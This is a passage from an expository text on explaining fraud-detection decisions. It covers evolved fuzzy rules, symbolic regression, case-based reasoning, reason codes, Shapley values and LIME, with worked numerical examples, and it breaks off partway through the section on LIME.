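A genetic algorithm can also choose the inputs and leave another method to build the detector. *An intelligent payment card fraud detection system* describes one that selected aggregated features, which summarise several payments, for use in fraud models. This can make a detector smaller. If the search cuts 200 inputs to 20, the number of pairs that might interact falls from 19,900 to 190, so an investigator has less to consider. But she still doesn't know how the remaining 20 combine. If she asks why the detector ignores the delivery address, the answer is again that the version without it had a higher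 fitness.

Whole rules are different because the search can produce something a person can read and apply.

### Bentley's fuzzy rules

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, evolved rules for fraud detection in *Evolving fuzzy detectives* (1999). He used genetic programming, a form of genetic algorithm whose candidates are expressions stored as trees. *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (Visbeek, Acar and den Hengst, 2023) describes how genetic programming works. The ends of the branches hold features, such as the amount, and the points where branches meet hold operators, such as "and". Crossover swaps whole branches between two trees, and mutation changes a single operator.

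Bentley's rules were also "fuzzy", meaning that a condition can be partly true. The rule in the example above treats a payment of €901 quite differently from one of €899. A fuzzy rule avoids this jump by giving each payment a degree of membership in a category such as "high amount", from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

Suppose membership in "high amount" is 0 up to €200 and then rises linearly to 1 at €1,000. A €640 phone has a membership of (640 − 200) / 800 = 0.55. If membership in "new account" falls linearly from 1 on the first day to 0 on day 60, an account 12 days old has a membership of 0.8.

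The rule "amount is high and account is new" needs a way to combine 0.55 and 0.8. Gerdes and Acar (2024), in *Integrating Fuzzy Logic into Deep Symbolic Regression*, compare three standard definitions of "and":

| Meaning of "and" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel: take the smaller | min(0.55, 0.8) | 0.55 |
| Product: multiply | 0.55 × 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Łukasiewicz: add, subtract 1, stop at 0 | 0.55 + 0.8 − 1 | 0.35 |

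With a threshold of 0.5, only the first version raises a flag. An investigator could understand the rule's wording and still predict the wrong result, because the rule doesn't define "and".

A slightly longer rule, invented for illustration, could be "suspicious if the amount is high and the account is new, or if there were many purchases in the last hour". The phone was the fourth purchase within an hour, which we assume has a membership of 0.7 in "many purchases". If "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger, the first half of the rule gives 0.55 and the second 0.7, so the whole rule gives 0.7.

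An investigator can see from this that the burst of purchases determined the score, so she asks the cardholder about the other three purchases before she asks about the phone. If he was buying presents and placed four orders in a row, she knows which part of the rule has an innocent explanation. She can then check the other part and find that it would have raised a flag by itself, at 0.55. If the same thing happens every December, she can propose changing "many purchases" for that month.

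Bentley evaluated his system on intelligibility, speed, accuracy and the handling of noisy data. He found that many factors affected accuracy, while intelligibility and speed seemed to depend mainly on the membership functions, the curves that turn a number into a degree of "high" or "new". He also found that the loss of accuracy could grow with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise could quadruple the loss. The paper's catalogue entry lists two standard test sets, iris flowers and breast-cancer cases, so these findings don't come from fraud data.

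The curves matter so much to a reader because the range each label covers depends on the data. According to the same entry, Bentley's system first sorted the values of each attribute into three clusters, which are easy to name "low", "medium" and "high". At a jeweller's, "high" might start at €3,000, and an investigator who assumes it starts at €500 will misread every rule that uses the word.

The problem gets worse if each rule has its own curves. *Inferring descriptive and approximate fuzzy rules for credit scoring using evolutionary algorithms* compares two kinds of evolved rule. Each "approximate" rule defines its own membership functions, so "high" could start at €400 in one rule and €900 in the next. "Descriptive" rules all share one set of definitions that people can put into words, so an investigator has to learn them only once.

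Bentley's group then tested its system on real fraud data. *Fuzzy Darwinian Detection of Credit Card Fraud* (Bentley, Kim and colleagues, 2000) reports good accuracy and intelligibility in classifying card transactions as suspicious or not. Bentley also tested the system on home insurance claims, of which only about 0.5% were fraudulent. But Phua and colleagues point out that neither study compared the system directly with other methods. It is therefore unclear whether the evolved rules caught as much fraud as a neural network would have, or whether a simpler program could have found equally good rules.

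In *An Evolutionary Computing Approach to Building Intelligent Frauds Detection Systems*, Kim, Bentley and Park (2001) proposed a self-adjusting method that evolves new sets of rules because fraud keeps changing. This would help detection, but investigators would have to keep learning new rules, and the bank would need to save the old ones to explain past flags.

### Long rules, lucky rules and committees

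Evolved rules tend to collect useless conditions. "Amount over €900, amount over €400 and account under 30 days old" flags the same payments as the first rule in the example, so it also has a fitness of 28. The formula doesn't favour the shorter rule, so crossover can keep adding useless conditions, and after many generations a reader may be unable to tell which conditions matter.

One remedy is to lower a rule's score for each condition it contains. If the bank subtracts 0.5 per condition, the cluttered rule falls to 26.5, below the short one at 27. The useful three-condition rule with "at night" still leads with 30.5. Visbeek and colleagues instead set a minimum and a maximum length, and found that more complex formulas did not necessarily perform better. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025), which concerns a different kind of prediction,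 calls evolved formulas only "potentially interpretable", for instance when they contain few operations, features and constants.

A short rule can still be wrong, because a search that tries thousands of candidates will find some that fit the data by luck. If 10,000 worthless rules each flag ten payments at random, from data in which 5% of payments are fraud, about ten of the rules will flag four or more frauds and so appear to be right at least 40% of the time. A genetic algorithm will select these rules and breed new ones from them. Readability can make the problem worse, because people easily invent explanations for chance patterns, such as a higher rate of fraud on Tuesdays.

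The usual protection is to test the surviving rules on later payments. Some systems also require stronger evidence for rules that flag few cases. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) uses a Wilson bound, a cautious estimate of how often a rule's flags are right, which is lower when there is little data. With the common 95% setting, a rule that is right on 4 of 10 flags is rated at only 19%, while one that is right on 40 of 100 is rated at 32%. Even at 19%, a rule that got its 4 right by luck looks much better than the 5% base rate, so it still needs testing on new data.

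SR-Fraud alternates between proposing and selecting, as a genetic algorithm does, though it isn't one. A large language model rates each payment from 1 to 5, and the system blocks payments rated 4 or 5. Once a week, a language model studies past errors and suggests conditions. An ordinary program combines these into rules, each with one condition on the amount and one or two others, and tests them against known outcomes. Rules that pass can block a payment rated 3, and a separate release condition can let through a payment rated 4.

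Tan and colleagues tested this on 16,140 payments from a production system, after removing many honest payments so that about 5% were fraud. With the best-performing language model, the tested rules raised the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent by 5.4 percentage points and the share of fraud caught by 7.3 points, without much change in the number of payments blocked. When the models kept their lessons as untested free text, they blocked between 15% and 41% of all payments.

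Once a live rule blocks the payments that match it, the bank can no longer observe how those payments would have turned out. The rule's fitness becomes hard to measure again, and a rule that has stopped being useful may stay in place. The same would apply to an evolved rule that blocked payments.

Rules added on top of an opaque detector also explain only some of its decisions. In SR-Fraud, an analyst can read the rule that turned a 3 into a block, but no such rule explains an ordinary 5. Similarly, the rules in *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) are designed to catch patterns that a fixed fraud detector misses, so they can't explain the flags it was already raising. The paper prompts a language model for 50 rules at a time and steers it towards the features that did least to raise the detector's scores on past frauds.

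Engineers can also keep several evolved rules and let them vote, so the detector depends less on one lucky rule. If a flag needs three votes from five rules, the analyst can read the rules that voted for it. Predicting how the five rules will behave together in general is harder, because 16 different combinations of votes raise a flag. A flag based on an average is even harder to explain. If five fuzzy rules give results of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their average of 0.54 passes a threshold of 0.5, but the analyst can't point to any one rule as the reason.

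### Formulas instead of rules

Genetic programming can also produce a formula that computes a fraud score, which is called symbolic regression. Visbeek and colleagues combined symbolic regression with a neural network. The network generates formulas, a genetic algorithm improves them over several generations, and training on the best results helps the network generate better formulas. Only the final formula scores payments. A fraud expert was able to understand the formula and compare it with existing knowledge in the field.

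The data set was PaySim, a simulated record of about 6.3 million mobile-money transactions, 0.13% of them fraudulent. Gerdes and Acar added fuzzy logic to the method on the same data, because "and", "or" and "if … then" are closer to everyday speech than algebra. Their version performed worse than the leading models, and they attribute this to information lost in turning numbers into fuzzy categories.

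Their "if … then" statements are also easy to misread. In all three of their definitions, such a statement counts as completely true when its "if" part is completely false. When the statement's value serves as the fraud score, a payment can get a high score because it doesn't meet the condition, which is the opposite of what most readers would assume.

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, found a formula for detecting fraud without an evolutionary search. They chose the formula's general form in advance, as a sum of terms in which features are raised to powers and multiplied together, then fitted the numbers in it by the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains neural networks. On PaySim, the formula caught 68% of the frauds, and 94% of its flags were correct.

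The formula has two terms. The first mostly lowers the score of ordinary payments compared with transfers and cash withdrawals. The second grows with the sender's balance before the transaction, raised to the power 1.42, so doubling the balance multiplies this term by about 2.7. Lumadjeng and colleagues conclude that fraudsters disproportionately target accounts with a lot of money.

The method needs positive inputs, so it rescales them, for example to run from 1 to 10. If balances between €0 and €900,000 are rescaled this way, "doubling" from 1 to 2 means going from an empty account to one with €100,000. An investigator therefore needs the conversion as well as the formula to interpret the formula in euros.

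PaySim's fraudsters are also simulated, so the formula may describe the simulator better than it describes real fraud. Gerdes and Acar warn that PaySim cancels fraudulent transactions and leaves the balances unchanged. Using the balance columns directly would therefore make detectors look better than they are, and the simulator's creators ask researchers not to do it. Whether this affects Lumadjeng's result depends on how the team prepared those columns. But anyone who reads the formula can see that its main fraud signal is a balance, and so knows to check how the balances were prepared.

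## Case-based reasoning: past cases as reasons

An evolved rule or formula condenses many past frauds, so an analyst who reads it can't see the individual payments behind it. A case-based reasoning system keeps those payments. When it flags the €640 phone purchase, it can show the analyst the most similar past payments and how each one turned out. Supporters of the method treat these cases as the reason for the flag. The cases are easy to read, but the analyst also needs to know why the system picked them and how it used them to calculate a score.

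### The four steps

Researchers usually divide case-based reasoning into four steps:

1. Retrieve: the system finds the stored cases most similar to the new one.
2. Reuse: it proposes an outcome based on theirs, with an adjustment if the cases differ in a way that matters.
3. Revise: somebody checks the proposal, for instance by calling the cardholder, and corrects it if it is wrong.
4. Retain: the system stores the new case with its confirmed outcome.

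The last step lets the system learn without retraining. If an investigator confirms a fraud at noon, the system can compare a payment made at one o'clock with that case.

Fraud detectors often use a simplified version of this method. The outcome is usually just "fraud" or "genuine", which leaves little to adjust in the second step. The stored cases may also be just lists of values with a class attached. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, call this simpler approach instance-based reasoning and say that a typical case contains richer information and has some internal structure.

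An analyst who sees a stored row such as "€540, 2:00, fraud" learns only that a similar payment was fraudulent. With the full case file, she might also learn that the thief had changed the delivery address the day before, and she could check whether the same thing happened before the flagged payment.

Fuller cases are particularly useful when nobody has a good general account of the fraud. Curet and Jackson, in *Issues for Auditors Designing Case-Based Reasoning Systems*, give the example of fraud by company managers, because no theory describes a typical case. In their method, designers ask experts which features describe the cases they have witnessed, then return the combined list to them until they agree on it. The designers then collect cases, adding fictitious ones if necessary. Some findings suggest they need at least 50 cases for each possible outcome. Auditors should be able to tell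 which cases are fictitious, because an invented case is a poor reason to suspect a manager.

### How the system decides what is similar

One of Aamodt and Plaza's examples is a physician whose patient reminds him of another he treated two weeks earlier. He can reuse the earlier diagnosis if the two patients share important symptoms, but not if they merely have the same hair colour. A computer needs somebody, or some procedure, to specify which fields are symptoms and which are hair colour. A common way to do this is a weighted distance:

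distance = √(*w*₁(*z*₁ − *x*₁)² + *w*₂(*z*₂ − *x*₂)² + …)

Here *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the new payment's values, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are a stored payment's values, and each *w* is the weight of one field. A larger weight makes differences in that field count more, and a weight of zero makes the system ignore the field.

Suppose the new payment is for the €640 phone, bought at 2:00, and the system compares payments only by amount, in hundreds of euros, and time, in hours. In this invented table, the third-last column gives the outcome of each stored payment, and the last two give its distance from the phone payment under two different weightings of amount and time.

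| Stored payment | Amount | Time | Outcome | Distance, both weights 1 | Distance, amount weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €540 | 2:00 | Fraud | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | €640 | 4:00 | Genuine | 2 | 2 |
| C | €840 | 2:00 | Genuine | 2 | 1 |
| D | €240 | 2:00 | Fraud | 4 | 2 |
| E | €640 | 6:00 | Genuine | 4 | 4 |
| F | €1,140 | 2:00 | Fraud | 5 | 2.5 |

With both weights at 1, the five nearest payments are A to E, at distances 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4. Two of the five were fraud, so a plain vote gives a score of 2/5 = 0.40.

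The system can instead give nearer payments more weight by counting each vote as 1 divided by the distance. The five votes are then worth 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, for a total of 2.5. The two frauds, A and D, contribute 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the score is 1.25/2.5 = 0.50. If the bank's threshold is 0.45, the system flags the phone payment under the weighted vote but not under the plain vote. The score also depends on how many neighbours the system uses. A plain vote gives 1.00 with only the nearest payment and 0.33 with the nearest three.

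Suppose an engineer lowers the weight on amount from 1 to 0.25. Differences in amount now count half as much in the distance, because the formula takes a square root. Payment F replaces E among the nearest five. Three of the five are now frauds, so the plain vote rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and the inverse-distance vote from 0.50 to about 0.66. The phone payment and the stored payments have not changed, but the analyst sees a different set of precedents and a higher score.

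The choice of units also acts as a weight. Measuring amounts in units of €200 instead of €100 has the same effect as lowering the weight to 0.25. For times of day, simple subtraction puts 23:00 and 1:00 twenty-two hours apart, so somebody has to program the distance to wrap around midnight. Merchant types have no natural distance, so somebody must decide whether a jeweller is closer to an electronics shop than to a bakery.

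The analyst also needs to know what share of the case base is fraud, because she can't tell from the five precedents on her screen. If the share is 0.1%, the same as in the payment stream, five payments picked at random would include two or more frauds only about once in 100,000 tries, so finding two among the nearest five is a strong warning. If engineers have filled half the case base with frauds, five random payments would contain 2.5 frauds on average, so two is slightly fewer than expected.

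### Wheeler and Aitken's hardest cases

Wheeler and Aitken (2000), in *Multiple algorithms for fraud detection*, tried case-based reasoning on credit applications that other software could not settle. A British supplier of fraud-detection systems wanted to send fewer applications to human investigators. Its software already referred only about 400 of every million, according to *CBR Projects*, a summary from AIAI, the Edinburgh University institute that carried out the work. The case base contained only these referred applications. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* adds that each application had more than 100 attributes, so an investigator could not compare two at a glance.

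The researchers found that they couldn't divide the data into a region of fraud and a region of honest applications, which is a serious problem for a detector that works by drawing a boundary. But the number and distribution of frauds near a new application still helped predict whether it was fraudulent. A single similar fraud would have been weak evidence in such data, so the system had to consider the whole neighbourhood.

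It did this with several algorithms that each analysed the retrieved cases differently. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* lists them as probabilistic curve, best match, negative selection, density selection and default. An adaptive combination of neighbourhood-based and probabilistic algorithms performed best.

In initial tests, the system recognised 80% of the non-fraudulent applications and 52% of the frauds. Suppose that 100 of the 400 referred applications were frauds (the real share may have been quite different). If the bank approved every application the system classified as genuine, 288 would need no investigation, but 48 of those would be frauds. Of the 112 left for investigators, 52 would be frauds, or 46%, compared with 25% of the original 400.

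A bank is unlikely to want to approve 48 suspicious applications that its older software had caught. The results look more useful if the bank uses the system only to decide which applications to check first. AIAI says that the system could rank applications from most to least suspicious. A fraud near the bottom of the list would then be checked later rather than approved, as long as investigators have time to reach it.

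Claims about its performance relative to other methods vary. According to the survey, Wheeler and Aitken claimed rates 20% higher than those of common algorithms, for both frauds and honest applications. According to AIAI's summary, performance was similar to that of related work on comparable problems, but precise figures would need more thorough testing. The summary also reports that extensive testing in a follow-up project supported the method, but it gives no numbers.

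### When several algorithms vote

The combination makes it harder to say why the system flagged an application. With the first set of neighbours in the phone example, an algorithm that copies the nearest case, A, classifies the application as fraud. A majority vote of the five nearest classifies it as genuine, because only two were frauds. The inverse-distance vote gives exactly 0.50, which favours neither answer. An analyst looking at the same five precedents might be unable to predict the system's answer.

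The answer depends on how the system resolves the disagreement. The survey names three strategies that Wheeler and Aitken used: sequential resolution, best guess and combined confidence. A system that tries its algorithms in a fixed order and accepts the first confident answer can give the analyst a fairly good reason, such as "the closest match was a fraud, and we check the closest match first". She can then open A and decide whether the resemblance is meaningful.

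If the system instead adds up the confidence of every algorithm, the reason becomes a sum. The investigator can read "Closest match: 0.9 for fraud; majority: 0.6 for genuine; density: 0.5 for fraud", but she can't see from it why 0.9 from one algorithm should outweigh 0.6 from another. An adaptive system may also change each algorithm's weight as results come in. She can still inspect the precedents, which are real cases, but she has lost the simple connection between them and the verdict, which was the main advantage of showing them.

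### Are precedents good reasons?

Adedoyin, Kapetanakis and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Fraud in Mobile Money Transfer Using Case-Based Reasoning*, call the method "more transparent than black-box models" such as neural networks because it justifies a decision by precedent. This is the usual argument for case-based reasoning. Their screen shows the three past transactions nearest to the new one, how similar each is, and whether each was fraudulent.

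Researchers on the FEDAURA Project at the University of York, which aimed to detect false benefit claims, also planned to use retrieved claims as explanations, possibly with a summary and a list of any expert rules that had applied. They intended to measure how much accuracy they would lose by using this approach instead of other methods. Adedoyin and colleagues acknowledge that, in earlier work, a simplified case-based model was less accurate than a neural network of similar complexity and had a relatively high rate of false positives.

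A precedent gives an analyst more to work with than a bare score of 0.91. She can open the old file, see how a colleague reached the verdict and look for the same signs in the new case. She can also notice differences that the system doesn't measure, such as the customer having told the bank last week that he was moving house. Curet and Jackson distinguish a "directing" system, which gives the user a solution adapted from past cases, from an "indicating" one, which lets the user explore neighbouring cases and draw her own conclusions. Precedents are more convincing as reasons in an indicating system, because the analyst doesn't have to trust the system's way of turning them into a score.

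But the similarity measure can be as hard to justify as a neural network's weights. Adedoyin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to weight the five kinds of information in theirs: transaction type, client, date, location and amount. The algorithm started with 1,000 candidates, each containing a set of weights and the number of neighbours to consult. Crossover averaged the parents' weights instead of swapping parts.

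On 2,000 simulated transactions, the best version caught 93% of the frauds, and 86% of its flags were correct. The published tables contain some inconsistencies, but if they are read so that their totals agree, the system caught 155 of 167 frauds with evolved weights and 130 with equal weights. The evolved weights also raised false positives from 14 to 25. An analyst can read the five weights more easily than a neural network, but only their performance justifies them, and they determine which precedents she sees.

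AIAI's *Case-based Reasoning* says that developers typically customise the similarity measure heavily for each problem, and AIAI's own software includes a genetic algorithm to optimise performance. FEDAURA planned to find similar claims with AURA, a pattern-matching technology based on neural networks, because comparing claims one at a time would be too slow with more than five million new ones a year. Investigators would then have seen readable precedents chosen by a neural network.

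As one remedy, Curet and Jackson suggest letting users set the weights themselves. An analyst who believes the hour is irrelevant could set its weight to zero and see whether the frauds remain near the top. This is a useful check on a single case, but she could also adjust the weights until the precedents support what she already thinks. The bank should therefore record the weights she used.

A wrong label can do more damage in case-based reasoning than in a network trained on thousands of cases. If payment A in the example was in fact genuine, the plain vote falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the inverse-distance vote falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Such errors are hard to rule out because, according to the survey, nobody can be absolutely certain of the intention behind a transaction. The fourth step can also spread an error. If an investigator wrongly clears a payment and the system retains it as genuine,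 it becomes a reason to clear similar payments.

But an analyst can find and fix such an error. She opens A, sees that the cardholder later withdrew his complaint, and changes the label. The next score uses the corrected label. A bank with a neural network would have to retrain it before the correction affected any scores.

Even a correct precedent shows only that a similar payment was fraudulent. If frauds are unusually common among payments like this one, the resemblance is a good statistical reason to check it, but it isn't evidence of what this customer did. An honest person who buys a phone at two in the morning may match a past fraud in every field the system compares. Wheeler and Aitken's data give particular reason for caution, because the frauds and honest applications did not form separate regions.

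Comparing past fraud cases to legal precedent can mislead, because a court's earlier decision comes with reasons and has authority over later cases, while a past fraud label has neither. HYPO, a legal reasoning program that Aamodt and Plaza describe, is a better model for investigators. It used precedents to construct and assess arguments for both sides instead of producing a single answer. In the same way, a fraud screen could show the closest fraud and the closest genuine payment, even if all five nearest neighbours were frauds. The analyst could then look for what distinguishes the two and check it before calling the customer.

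### Using past cases to check another model

A bank can keep its neural network and use past cases only to help analysts judge its flags. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) present such a system in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*. A separate model raises the flag, and the case-based system shows the analyst a picture of similar past cases to help her decide whether to trust the flag. If most of the similar payments that the model flagged turned out to be genuine, she has a reason to doubt the new flag.

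The precedents show the model's track record on payments like this one. They don't need to explain how the model computed its score, and they couldn't, because the model didn't use them. A score of 0.91 can be justified for some kinds of payment and much too high for others. Several false positives among similar past payments would warn the analyst of this, even if she knew nothing about the model.

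The result again depends on what counts as similar, and Weerts and colleagues compared four distance functions. Their new idea was to compare payments by the explanations of their scores, using SHAP, a method that measures how much each input raised or lowered a score. Two payments can then be similar because their inputs affected the scores in similar ways, even if the payments themselves look different.

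Suppose SHAP attributes 0.60 of the phone's score to the burst of purchases in the last hour and almost nothing to the amount. The case base contains a flagged €650 television, for which SHAP attributes 0.60 to a new delivery address, and an €80 grocery order, flagged because it was the fourth purchase in an hour. A distance based mainly on amounts would retrieve the television, while one based on explanations would retrieve the grocery order.

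If the groceries and a dozen other bursts of shopping turned out to be legitimate, the analyst learns that the model tends to give bursts too much weight. She couldn't learn this from the television purchase. But the comparison is only useful if SHAP describes the model's behaviour correctly. If it wrongly attributes the flag to the burst, the system will retrieve irrelevant cases, and the display may show no sign of the error. As with extracted rules, the bank also has to recompute the stored scores and explanations whenever it retrains the model.

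Weerts and colleagues first ran a simulated test that replaced the analyst's judgement with plain and inverse-distance votes among the retrieved cases, like those in the phone example. They concluded that the display could be useful for processing flags. This supports the claim that the neighbours contain relevant information, but an analyst may not weigh them as consistently as a formula does. A tired analyst may fix on the one fraud that resembles last week's big case, or ignore the display altogether.

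They then asked four fraud analysts at Rabobank, a large Dutch bank, to try the system. The analysts rated it as useful and easy to use. A small test like this is a sensible way to find out whether professionals can understand a new display and would be willing to use it, but it can't show much more. With four people, one enthusiast or sceptic shifts the average considerably, and analysts can like a display that doesn't improve their decisions. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to compare the speed and accuracy of analysts with and without the display.

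### Precedents for language models

Recent systems retrieve past cases for a language model to use. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system for money-laundering alerts that collects evidence including the customer's profile, the transactions, the rule that raised the alert and, where available, similar historical cases or investigators' notes. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives retrieved reference cases to an AI agent that examines difficult fraud cases, and studies whether disagreement between the agent and the original detector can identify which cases need a human reviewer.

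Investigators' notes could add some of the detail that rows of numbers lack. In the money-laundering system, ordinary filters first narrow the search for past cases by attributes such as time, place, product and type of rule. A second search then ranks the remaining cases by how relevant their text is to the alert. An investigator can easily check the filters, but would find it much harder to explain why the second search ranked one case above another.

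The language model may introduce further errors by misreading a precedent or overlooking an important difference. The money-laundering system gives every piece of evidence a fixed identifier that the model can cite. If the model cites an old case as a match for the new alert, the investigator can open that case and judge the resemblance herself.

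## Kinds of explanation for a flag, and whether they are true to the detector

Past cases can help an investigator judge a flag without showing why the detector raised it. "The reason for the flag" can mean what caused the score, what evidence there is of fraud, or what justifies acting against the customer. Most methods of explaining flags address only the cause of the score, and they sometimes identify it incorrectly.

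### One word, three meanings

*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes a case in which these meanings differ. The researchers worked with Achmea, a large Dutch insurer whose detector scored sick-leave policies. The records used a stand-in such as 9999 for missing values, which pushed the detector's cut-offs to unrealistic values. One resulting condition for fraud was that a sickness had lasted less than 50 years. Practically every real sickness meets that condition, so it only separates records with a real duration from records with a stand-in.

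If this condition raises a policy's score, an explanation that lists it as a cause is accurate, but a filled-in duration is hardly a sign of deceit. Suppose the investigator then discovers that the doctor who signed the sick note had retired two years before signing it. This is evidence of fraud, but it didn't affect the score because the detector has no input for it. Whether the insurer should stop paying depends on how strong the evidence is, how the claimant answers it and how much harm a mistake would do, so a weak suspicion can justify a phone call without justifying a refusal to pay.

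The methods below all produce post-hoc explanations, which a second procedure computes after the detector has produced its score. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the detector computed. An explanation that sounds sensible may describe something the detector never used, and the 50-year condition is faithful even though it sounds absurd.

### Reason codes

According to FICO's *In Fraud Detection, We Can Live with the “Black Box”*, every Falcon score comes with three reason codes for the most influential factors. HNC's original fraud patent doesn't insist on one way of computing them. Gopinathan and colleagues allow any technique that can track the reasons, but they prefer one from another HNC patent, which Levey (1995) describes in *Neural network having expert system functionality*:

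1. The program treats one input as unknown and recomputes the score. It typically replaces a number with its average and a yes-or-no input with a value halfway between yes and no.
2. It counts the resulting drop in the score as that input's contribution.
3. It repeats this for every known input.
4. It rescales the contributions so that the largest is 100, and separates out those below a cut-off that the user chooses.

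The card-and-phone network shows how much depends on the replacement value. Suppose a bank has this invented sample of 1,000 payments:

| Card | Phone | Payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 940 | 0 |
| Abroad | Abroad | 45 | 0 |
| Abroad | Home | 5 | 1 |
| Home | Abroad | 10 | 1 |

Suppose a flagged payment has the card abroad and the phone at home. If the program replaces either input with 0.5, the score falls from 1 to 0.5. The two inputs therefore contribute equally, and the analyst sees both locations that make up the mismatch.

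If the program uses averages instead, it replaces the card input with 0.05 and the phone input with 0.055, because 50 cards and 55 phones in the sample are abroad. Replacing the card input lowers the score by 0.95, while replacing the phone input lowers it by only 0.055. After rescaling, the card scores 100 and the phone about 6. With a cut-off of 20, which Levey uses in a loan example, the phone no longer counts as a significant reason. The analyst reads "card used abroad", which is also true of the 45 customers who were paying on a trip.

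In a later HNC patent, *Fast explanations of scored observations*, Titan (1998) objects that using averages assumes the network is effectively linear and can be very unreliable for payments unlike those in the training data. It is also slow, since 100 inputs require 100 extra scores for each payment.

Titan proposed preparing a table in advance. For each input, the program sorts past payments into ranges, or bins, and records the average score in each bin. People write phrases to describe the bins, such as one for purchases in a high-risk type of store. When a new payment arrives, the program looks up its bin for every input and reports the inputs whose bins have average scores closest to the payment's actual score.

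Suppose the payment for the €640 phone scored 0.91, and past payments scored an average of 0.70 when they were at least the fourth in an hour, 0.30 when they were made at night, and 0.20 when they were for between €600 and €700. The program would list the burst of purchases first, then the time of day, then the amount. This takes only a few look-ups, so a bank can do it for every payment.

But the table doesn't show how the network combined the inputs. In the sample above, payments with the card abroad have an average score of 5/50 = 0.10, and payments with the phone at home average 5/945, or about 0.005. Both are far below the flagged payment's score of 1. Titan allows a threshold that removes poor matches, and here it could remove both reasons. His method doesn't assume that the network is linear, but it considers one input at a time, so it can miss the interaction between inputs that caused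 the flag.

An explanation based on average past scores can list an input that the network ignores. Suppose the network gives the customer's web browser no weight, but fraudsters in one large attack all used the same browser. Past payments from that browser have a high average score, so "unusual browser" can appear as a reason. Changing the browser wouldn't alter the score, so it didn't cause the flag, though it might still be useful evidence to an investigator.

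### Shapley values

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. SHAP calculates these numbers with a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Weerts and colleagues used SHAP to find similar flagged payments.

The calculation starts with a value *v*(*S*) for every set of inputs *S*. This is the average score when the inputs in *S* keep the payment's real values and other values, chosen for comparison, fill in the rest. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the formula for input *j* in a detector with *d* inputs:

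φ*ⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that doesn't contain *j*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The last bracket is the change in the score when *j* is added to the set. The factorials weight these changes as if the inputs were added in a random order. With two inputs there are two orders, so each counts for half.

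When the customer pays on a trip, card and phone are both abroad. The baseline is an ordinary purchase at home, (0,0). Switching the card from home to abroad raises the score from 0 to 1 if the card is switched first, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the phone has already been switched. The card's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and the phone's is 0 for the same reason. Yet both inputs matter, because changing either one alone would raise a flag.

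The traveller's payment wasn't flagged, but the same cancellation can happen in a payment that is. If the network also had an input for the amount, and a large amount pushed the traveller's score over the threshold, the attribution could list only the amount. An analyst might then assume that the detector hadn't used the locations.

The flagged payment, with the card abroad and the phone at home, is a better test of what an analyst would see. Its Shapley values depend on the comparison:

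| Comparison | Card abroad | Phone at home |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase at home | 1 | 0 |
| Payment on a trip | 0 | 1 |
| All 1,000 payments, fields filled in separately | 0.94 | 0.045 |
| Only payments that match the known field | 0.54 | 0.445 |

When a card is used away from home while the customer's phone is still at home, the explanation for the flag depends on which normal payment the bank compares it with. Only the card's location is unusual compared with a purchase at home, and only the phone's is unusual compared with a payment on a trip. Both explanations are correct, but an analyst who doesn't know which comparison the bank chose could draw opposite conclusions from them.

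The last two rows both draw on the whole sample, but they fill in the phone's location differently when the only information given is that the card is abroad. The third row takes it from all 1,000 payments, of which 94.5% have the phone at home. The fourth takes it from only the 50 payments whose card was abroad, of which 10% have the phone at home. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) calls these the interventional and observational versions and points out that a single prediction can therefore have many different Shapley values.

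SHAP's supporters often emphasise that its answer is unique. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the theorem behind this, which Lundberg and Lee proved in 2017. It has three requirements:

- The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline.
- An input that equals its baseline value must get 0.
- If a change to the detector makes an input add at least as much in every combination, its attribution must not fall.

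Only Shapley values meet all three requirements, but the theorem applies only after someone has chosen *v*, and the table shows how much that choice can change the values. The phone was at home in both the payment and the baseline, so under the second requirement it had to get 0 in the first row, even though the flag depended on it.

According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the baseline is typically an average output or the output for an input that suits the field, such as an empty string for text. Fraud detection has no obvious equivalent to the empty string. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021), Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues compared one fraudulent card payment with only normal payments and then with only frauds. The explanations changed more for neural networks and large combinations of decision trees than for simpler models such as logistic regression. The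 experiment used only one payment, so it can't show how often explanations would change like this in a bank's queue.

SHAP values are also hard to calculate exactly, because a detector with 30 inputs has about 537 million combinations to consider for each input. SHAP programs therefore usually approximate. Psychoula and colleagues needed about 6 seconds to explain one neural-network score using 600 comparison payments and 34 seconds using 4,000. For a random forest, the times were 23 and 222 seconds. More comparison payments typically make the explanation more reliable, so a bank has to balance reliability against waiting time. Faster versions of SHAP exist for some kinds of detector, including those made of decision trees.

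### LIME's local approximation

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the detector around one payment with a simple weighted sum. In outline:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the payment.
2. It runs each copy through the detector.
3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the detector's scores.
5. It reports the inputs with the largest coefficients in that sum.

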